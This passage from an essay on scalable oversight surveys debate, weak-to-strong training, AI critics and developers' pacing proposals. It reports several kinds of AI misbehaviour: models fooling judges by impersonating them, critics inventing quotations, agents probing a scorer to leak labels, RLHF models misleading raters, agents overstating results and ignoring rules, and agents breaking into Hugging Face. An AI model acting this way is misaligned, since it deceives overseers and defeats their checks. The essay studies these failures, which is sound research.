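3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is

performance gap recovered = (result − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

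If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 75, and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 15/30, or 50%, of the gap. At 0% the student does no better than its supervisor, and at 100% it reaches the ceiling, so the poor labels haven't lowered its score.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the subject from the labels. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some representation of whether a program works, and even unreliable labels can indicate that this is what the developer wants to know. But the student could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

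Burns and colleagues found some of both, and the balance depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, the strongest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap when trained by the weakest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% with supervisors close to their own level. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

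The preference task is the closest of these to overseeing an AI system, because developers use such predictions as a reward. However, its "correct" labels are people's opinions. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict approval extremely well, but the test wouldn't show whether it knew of good answers the raters had failed to recognise.

Recent progress on preferences has been large in one setting and very small in another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000, the best method recovered 97%. That method also worked for judging answers to mathematics and programming problems. Another of the agents' methods worked on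 mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the student's unaided predictions, which were much worse on programming.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They had tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's opinions, and they suspect it wasn't a good one.

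The 97% result should also be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score, even though they couldn't see the correct labels. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up or down, which revealed the label. The best method's success on other datasets suggests that it didn't rely only on exploiting the scores in this way.

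A student model trained by a weaker supervisor can do worse than that supervisor on unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on images with 19 kinds of corruption, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. Christiano's overseer is likely to face unfamiliar cases too, because a model that foresees more than she does will propose actions unlike the ones she has judged before.

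### When the judge lacks the skill

Weak-to-strong training accepts the overseer's mistakes and relies on the student not to copy them. Debate and AI-written criticism are meant to prevent those mistakes, but how well they work depends heavily on what the judge is missing.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technical subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two answers to a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an answer that could be right or wrong, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

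This is a real improvement, but the supervision is still weak. A developer who rewarded a model according to these verdicts would reward the wrong answer about 42% of the time. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. In a larger pool of judgements, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgements were that confident. An overseer could rely on only the confident judgements and withhold judgement otherwise, but this would mean rejecting many good proposals.

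Language models gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to about chance. Using groups of AI judges didn't reliably fix this. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. But panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did benefit from discussion.

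*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why the results vary so much. The judges were given a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was right. In some trials they read only the solver's defence of its work, and in others they also read a separate critic's argument that the solution was right or wrong. Adding the critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference in the other two.

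The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the three successful pairs, the judges checked the argument in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two pairs, the figures were 31% and 53%, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion and rely on it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues point out, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

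Most of the benefit came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the more important mistake to prevent, because rewarding wrong solutions teaches a model to produce more of them. Further rounds of argument after the first critical statement changed hardly any verdicts.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. The arrangement therefore gives a developer roughly the critic's ability to spot mistakes, which helps a lot if the critic is honest and knows more than the judge. The critics weren't trained to win, so they had no practice at misleading anyone.

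These findings fit an earlier comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). Debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone on questions in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. It did help when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. A judge who heard from a single adviser was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Hearing an opponent as well made the judge much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only slightly worse at accepting a right one.

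### When the judge only lacks the text

Debate has worked best when the debaters had a document that the judge lacked but could have used to answer correctly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Judges who had not seen the story did much better after reading the debate.

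| Study | Judge | What the judge lacked | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | The story | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, about half misinformed | Expertise | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Some of the debaters' ability | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Some of the debaters' ability | 85% | 79% |
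| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Much of the debaters' ability | 72% | 48% |

A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore recovered about 62% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the text, by a measure borrowed from weak-to-strong training. Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made a single adviser more persuasive.

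Training the debaters seems to increase the benefit of debate somewhat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were right 4 percentage points more often after the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

These successes carry over poorly to Christiano's problem. A debater who knows something from a story can quote the decisive passage, and the judge can see that it settles the question. A model that has learned from a million past decisions which product launches will succeed has no such passage, because its advantage over the overseer is closer to a skill. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, also used stories that the judge could not read, and warns that debate may not extract everything the debaters know. On some questions, the best arguments on both sides may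 be too complex for the judge to choose between them.

### Training on a weak judge's verdicts

Training a model on a judge's verdicts gives it an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with difficult mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. In the simple version, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, another copy of the model first criticised the solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

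Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy.

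| Method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Training on the judge's verdicts alone | 72.6% |
| Training on the judge's verdicts after criticism | 74.7% |
| Training on correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. If we instead measure the gap from the judge's own accuracy, to allow comparison with weak-to-strong training, training on verdicts alone recovered about 56% and debate about 76%. Training on a weak judge's approval can thus produce a model considerably better than the judge, at least on problems where the judge has some ability.

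Both percentages are from the best point in training, which the researchers could identify because they had the answers. A developer without the answers would not know when to stop, and the simple version got worse if training continued past that point. The debate version's stability is probably more valuable to such a developer than its extra two percentage points of accuracy.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. However, the limit also prevents an honest critic from properly explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations.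 Letting the solver reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level achieved with the stronger judge.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to judge accurately whether a solution was right, but when trained to convince the judge of the truth, it improved very slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. This difficulty is consistent with Christiano's doubt that explanations would be enough to give an overseer what a model has learned.

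### How oversight changes with the ability gap

A single experiment tests an overseer against one model, but models keep improving. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and estimates how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the gap in general ability between them. It measures ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

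At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were

- 51.7% for debate;
- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game about identifying hidden enemies;
- 10.0% for finding backdoors in code;
- 9.4% for a game called Wargames.

These success rates are for nested oversight, in which a weak system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check a still stronger one. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. They were much higher in Debate than in the other games, but even there the overseer failed about half the time, which is too often to safely approve actions whose failure would be disastrous. The rates come from fitting a model to particular games, so they are better evidence of the direction of the trend than of the success rate to expect in practice.

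*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also found that weak-to-strong training produced larger improvements when the supervisor was closer in size to the student. This somewhat supports Christiano's plan of raising the overseer's ability along with the model's. Burns and colleagues tried a similar approach, having each model supervise a slightly larger one. This worked well on chess puzzles, but it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences, so small steps don't guarantee that each model can train the next one well.

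The best kind of help may also depend on how much weaker the overseer is than the model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement together. Cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did about 3% worse with stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreement reached in steps than to decide between two skilled opponents. The risk of cooperation is that two advisers who share a mistake will agree on it.

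### Answers that persuade without being right

Human raters can be fooled in much the same way as the mathematics judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which Jiaxin Wen also led, trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. The reward was based on human ratings, which is the usual way of making chatbots helpful. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

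Training made the answers more convincing without making them more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but the raters were short of time, and training rewarded wrong answers when they missed the errors.

The researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so people often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by human approval would probably have chosen the ones that misled people over the ones that were right more often. This is a small, measurable case of Christiano's dilemma, because the raters didn't reward correct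 answers that they couldn't recognise.

More time would have helped these raters, and seeing what happened when someone relied on an answer might have helped too. In the shopping experiments described earlier, Liang and colleagues found that showing raters a simulated result before they rated an answer kept training from leaving customers worse off. Across three kinds of advice, the method improved what users gained while keeping them highly satisfied. Some evidence also suggested that the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training.

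The MONA paper argues against this approach, warning that hindsight lets later events affect the reward for an earlier action, which can bring back multi-step reward hacking. For example, a programming model could write ten trivial tests and then a program that passes them. A rater who saw only the tests might be unimpressed, but one who saw a simulation in which every test passed could rate the model highly. Training would then favour the trivial tests.

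The assistant in the shopping experiments had little opportunity to interfere, because it took no further steps after the purchase. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulated result may not be enough for processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold. But such simulations would have to include the model's own later actions, which are the MONA researchers' concern. Hindsight therefore seems most useful for advice whose consequences don't depend on what the adviser does later.

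### Testing with the answers in hand

All these experiments need someone who knows the right answers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people working with an unreliable chatbot did much better than either the chatbot or the people alone. The researchers could tell because they had correct answers that the participants lacked. This design, known as sandwiching, places the model between a less knowledgeable overseer and a more knowledgeable source of truth, and Christiano's problem has no such source.

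The correct answers can also influence the methods that a test is supposed to evaluate. When Burns and colleagues used them to stop training at the best moment, students recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on preferences and 15 more on language tasks. They call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method, but they did check their methods against the answers many times during development. To limit the effect, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

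Automated research depends on the answers even more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to reduce known faults such as flattery and deception. After six hours, the agents on average beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. This work was chosen partly because set benchmarks determine whether a fix succeeds, so nobody has to judge the agents' work themselves. An agent that improves a method by submitting it for scoring hundreds of times can't do so when no one can score it.

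The models' knowledge in these experiments may also be unusually easy to draw out. Large language models are trained on human discussions of chess, science and programming, so their training data probably included answers to similar questions in words that people understand. People may have no words for what a future model learns from its own trials. Burns and colleagues offer some reassurance from image recognition. They used an old vision model to supervise a newer one that had learned from pictures without labels, and the newer model still became much more accurate than its supervisor. This reassurance is limited because people already had names for the objects in those pictures.

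A closer test would use knowledge that no person had when the judgement was made. The predictor of research results described earlier, which beat the experts' majority view by 64.4% to 48.9%, would suit such a test. Researchers could let similar experts question such a predictor, debate its forecasts, or read criticism of them, and then check the experts' choices against the results of new experiments. If the experts reached about 57%, they would have closed half the gap. The researchers would still learn the answers eventually, so the test couldn't cover consequences that nobody ever observes. But it would measure how much an overseer can gain from a model that has learned something from past results and can't explain it.

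## How AI developers check work and what it costs them

Developers who use AI systems for real work rarely have the answer keys that these experiments relied on. How much they lose by accepting only what they can check depends heavily on the kind of work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month. The problem, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers much like the determinant but without minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

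Someone who receives a Lean proof doesn't have to follow it, but she does have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. That is much less work than finding the proof or even understanding it, so checking is clearly easier than producing in this case, whether or not it is in general. In the earlier example with actions A and X, such an overseer would recognise every good case (*r* = 1) and almost never meet a disguised failure (*q* close to 0), so she could use everything the model found.

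In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weak version of a theorem about quantum games. The strong version remained one of his favourite open problems until OpenAI sent him a proof, as he describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumed the proof was correct because it apparently came with a Lean version, but he expected to need some time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning interesting but opaque. An overseer in his position loses very little by not understanding the proof straight away, at least if she only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Lean only checks that the proof is correct, so she would need another way to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

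OpenAI also wrote out its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). AI progress seems to have sped up most where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This fits the idea that developers get the most from models where they can safely reward results. But developers also chose to focus on those subjects, so the pattern doesn't show how much the difficulty of checking holds back progress in others.

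### Research that someone has to judge

Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results and rejected both.

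Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because the usual narrow tasks with checkable answers leave out open-ended research, and anonymous peer review is overloaded and inconsistent. The original authors were unusually well-informed overseers because they had already worked on the same question. They might still have undervalued an approach that differed from their own, and two cases are too few to show how often that happens.

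Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. Epoch AI then measured how much their inventions improved performance, so nobody had to rely on an expert's opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

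The models overstated these results in their write-ups. An overseer who judged the work by its write-up would have rewarded a method that barely helped. She could avoid this by measuring the gain herself, but she could not check a prediction this way if it were about, for example, which line of research will matter in five years.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has tried tasks that are harder to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks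 as well.

A good proposal that an overseer rejects because she can't see its merits is recorded as a failure, just as a bad one is, so these failures are not evidence that foresight was wasted. Only Epoch AI's test can be used to distinguish the two cases, because it measured results, and there the proposals were much worse than the human one. In the philosophy task, if people's judgement sets the standard, a model that saw further than they did would lose marks for it.

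Good checking also takes a lot of work and money. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models scored 65%, and grading them took more work than most standard tests do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take 3,200 hours of their time and probably cost more than a million dollars.

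Checking models' work takes more time as the models improve. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks would have to be about ten times as long a year later to be equally hard for the models, and the same exercise would take about 32,000 hours.

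Developers have responded partly by letting AI do the checking. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly also use them to write the tests and check the code. The MONA programming experiment imitated this arrangement, and ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that passed them. Clark's observation suggests that people at these companies no longer read much of the work themselves, but it doesn't show that their products have the same problem with trivial tests.

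### Judging the work and judging its source

When an overseer can't judge a piece of work, she may still have reasons to trust whoever produced it. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process behind it. A reader who knows no physics can't check a textbook on string theory, but she can find out whether respected professors wrote it. By "process" Carlsmith means the AI system and how its developer made it, which is broader than the individual reasoning steps that Ought wanted humans to follow.

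Most real judgements combine the two. A researcher who reviews a colleague's work usually has good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. She has less such evidence about an AI system, so she needs to examine its output more closely. This is one reason people's experience of checking each other's research is only a partial guide to checking AI research.

For Carlsmith, judging the process means asking how an AI system generalises from work people can check to work they can't. An overseer can study the system's behaviour in many situations or examine its internal workings. Good behaviour on work people can check doesn't settle how the system will behave on the rest, but bad behaviour is evidence of a problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team behind the NeurIPS experiment, reports that the agents ignored explicit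 rules about how long to explore, how often to have AI tools review their work, and how long the paper could be. This gives an overseer less reason to trust the parts of the paper she can't judge.

How much an overseer must rely on the process depends on the field. Carlsmith describes a range. At one end, a single number measures success, as in Epoch AI's test. Ordinary science comes next, where people argue about what an experiment means but can run another one. He worries most about conceptual work, such as philosophy or overall plans for making AI safe, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He hopes AI systems could first do a great deal of experimental alignment research, which people check fairly well, and that some of it would improve the methods for judging the rest.

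Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the fact that everyone faces these difficulties. A developer who wants AI to devise business strategies or make its models more capable must evaluate that work too, often long before the results are known. A safe developer's disadvantage would then be smaller than Christiano feared. But this argument applies less to the case Christiano had in mind, where a model learns from records of past decisions whose results are already known. Carlsmith sees limits to it too, partly because mistakes in alignment research may be more dangerous than mistakes elsewhere.

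### What developers have paid for oversight

In 2026 two leading developers made visible sacrifices for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The journalist Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety.

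After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the rules that followed. OpenAI's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

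These measures addressed containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer put it. They show that a leading developer will give something up for safety, but they don't show how much it would lose by rewarding only actions that its overseers understand. A pause is temporary, while approval reward could reduce a model's performance for as long as the developer uses it. This loss would also be harder to notice than an escape, which everyone at the company can see, because nobody sees the good actions that an overseer fails to approve.

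A few of the changes come closer to informed oversight. In August, OpenAI said it would expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning, from which an overseer may learn something about why a model chose an action. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. This amounts to judging a training run in advance, and OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for those industries because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

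Anthropic has accepted delays too. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its models' security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new top model to improve later ones.

METR's doubling time gives a rough measure of these delays. If time horizons double every 110 days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a delay of *d* days.

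| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in September | 11 days | 7% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve others | 14 days | 9% |
| Anthropic's postponed training | 6 weeks | 30% |
| A wait that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for all leading developers | 60–90 days | 46–76% |

The true cost is probably smaller, because a company can continue other research while one kind of work stops. But six weeks is a long delay when a rival could release a better model in that time.

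### Waiting together

A developer loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that developers must make models more capable at a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

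Such a wait would directly reduce the pressure to stay competitive. Suppose overseers need two months to understand what a new model is doing well enough to let it take part in AI research. Without an agreement, a developer that gives them two months falls behind one that doesn't. If everyone has to wait 90 days, the developer can give them that time without falling behind. If the overseers need two years, most of the disadvantage remains. The agreement also doesn't reduce the absolute burden of oversight, which Christiano expected to matter to some extent even without competition.

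The waiting time also has to be useful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Ninety days are enough to fix a security hole, but nobody has shown that they are enough to bring out knowledge that a model can't explain and its overseer can't check.

Enforcing the rule would also require someone to measure what the models contribute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. METR had unusually good access to the company, but much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the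 evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, so competition also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a slowdown is working.

### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of agreement on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how capable AI may become relative to people, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman added that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

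This bears more directly on Christiano's problem than a fixed wait does, because it would limit the gap between what the model and its overseer can foresee. If developers aren't allowed to build a model that foresees far more than its overseer, approval reward can't waste much. Safe systems would also be less likely to lose out to rivals that use strategies nobody can recognise, provided the agreement covered every serious competitor. But limiting the gap requires a way to measure it.

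Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to judge its progress more accurately.

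On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in reply and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

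The last drawback matters most here. A limit on perplexity would restrict what a model can learn by predicting text, but not what it can learn by trial and error. Developers who wanted better models would then rely more on rewards, and the quickest gains would often come from rewarding results. The agreement could therefore encourage training that teaches models to fake good results, although developers could also use the extra reinforcement learning to reward approved steps.

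In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much such a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined measure of ability rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He concludes that a limit would at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain. Under a real limit, companies would also put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

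### Objections to the developers' plans

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance through requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Dave Karpf raises different objections in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

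Both critics have reason to be suspicious, because a rule that keeps companies in their current order benefits the leading company, whatever its motives. But the rule could also reduce the pressure to use unsafe training, so their suspicion doesn't settle whether it would work. Their suspicion is a stronger argument about who should write the rule and check that companies follow it.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Sacks wanted developers to slow down voluntarily, with product liability rather than official approval to hold them accountable. The choice between official approval and liability resembles the choice between approval and outcome reward for a model, with the developer in the model's place. A regulator who must approve models in advance may block good ones because she can't confirm they are safe. A court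 that waits for harm avoids this mistake, but it can punish only harm that someone notices and traces to the developer, so liability gives companies little reason to prevent the failures that are hardest to detect.

A company that slows down voluntarily also loses ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic's rule requires a 14-day wait, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei proposes for all companies. The difference is what one would expect from a company that can't be sure its rivals will wait too, though Amodei may have other reasons for it.
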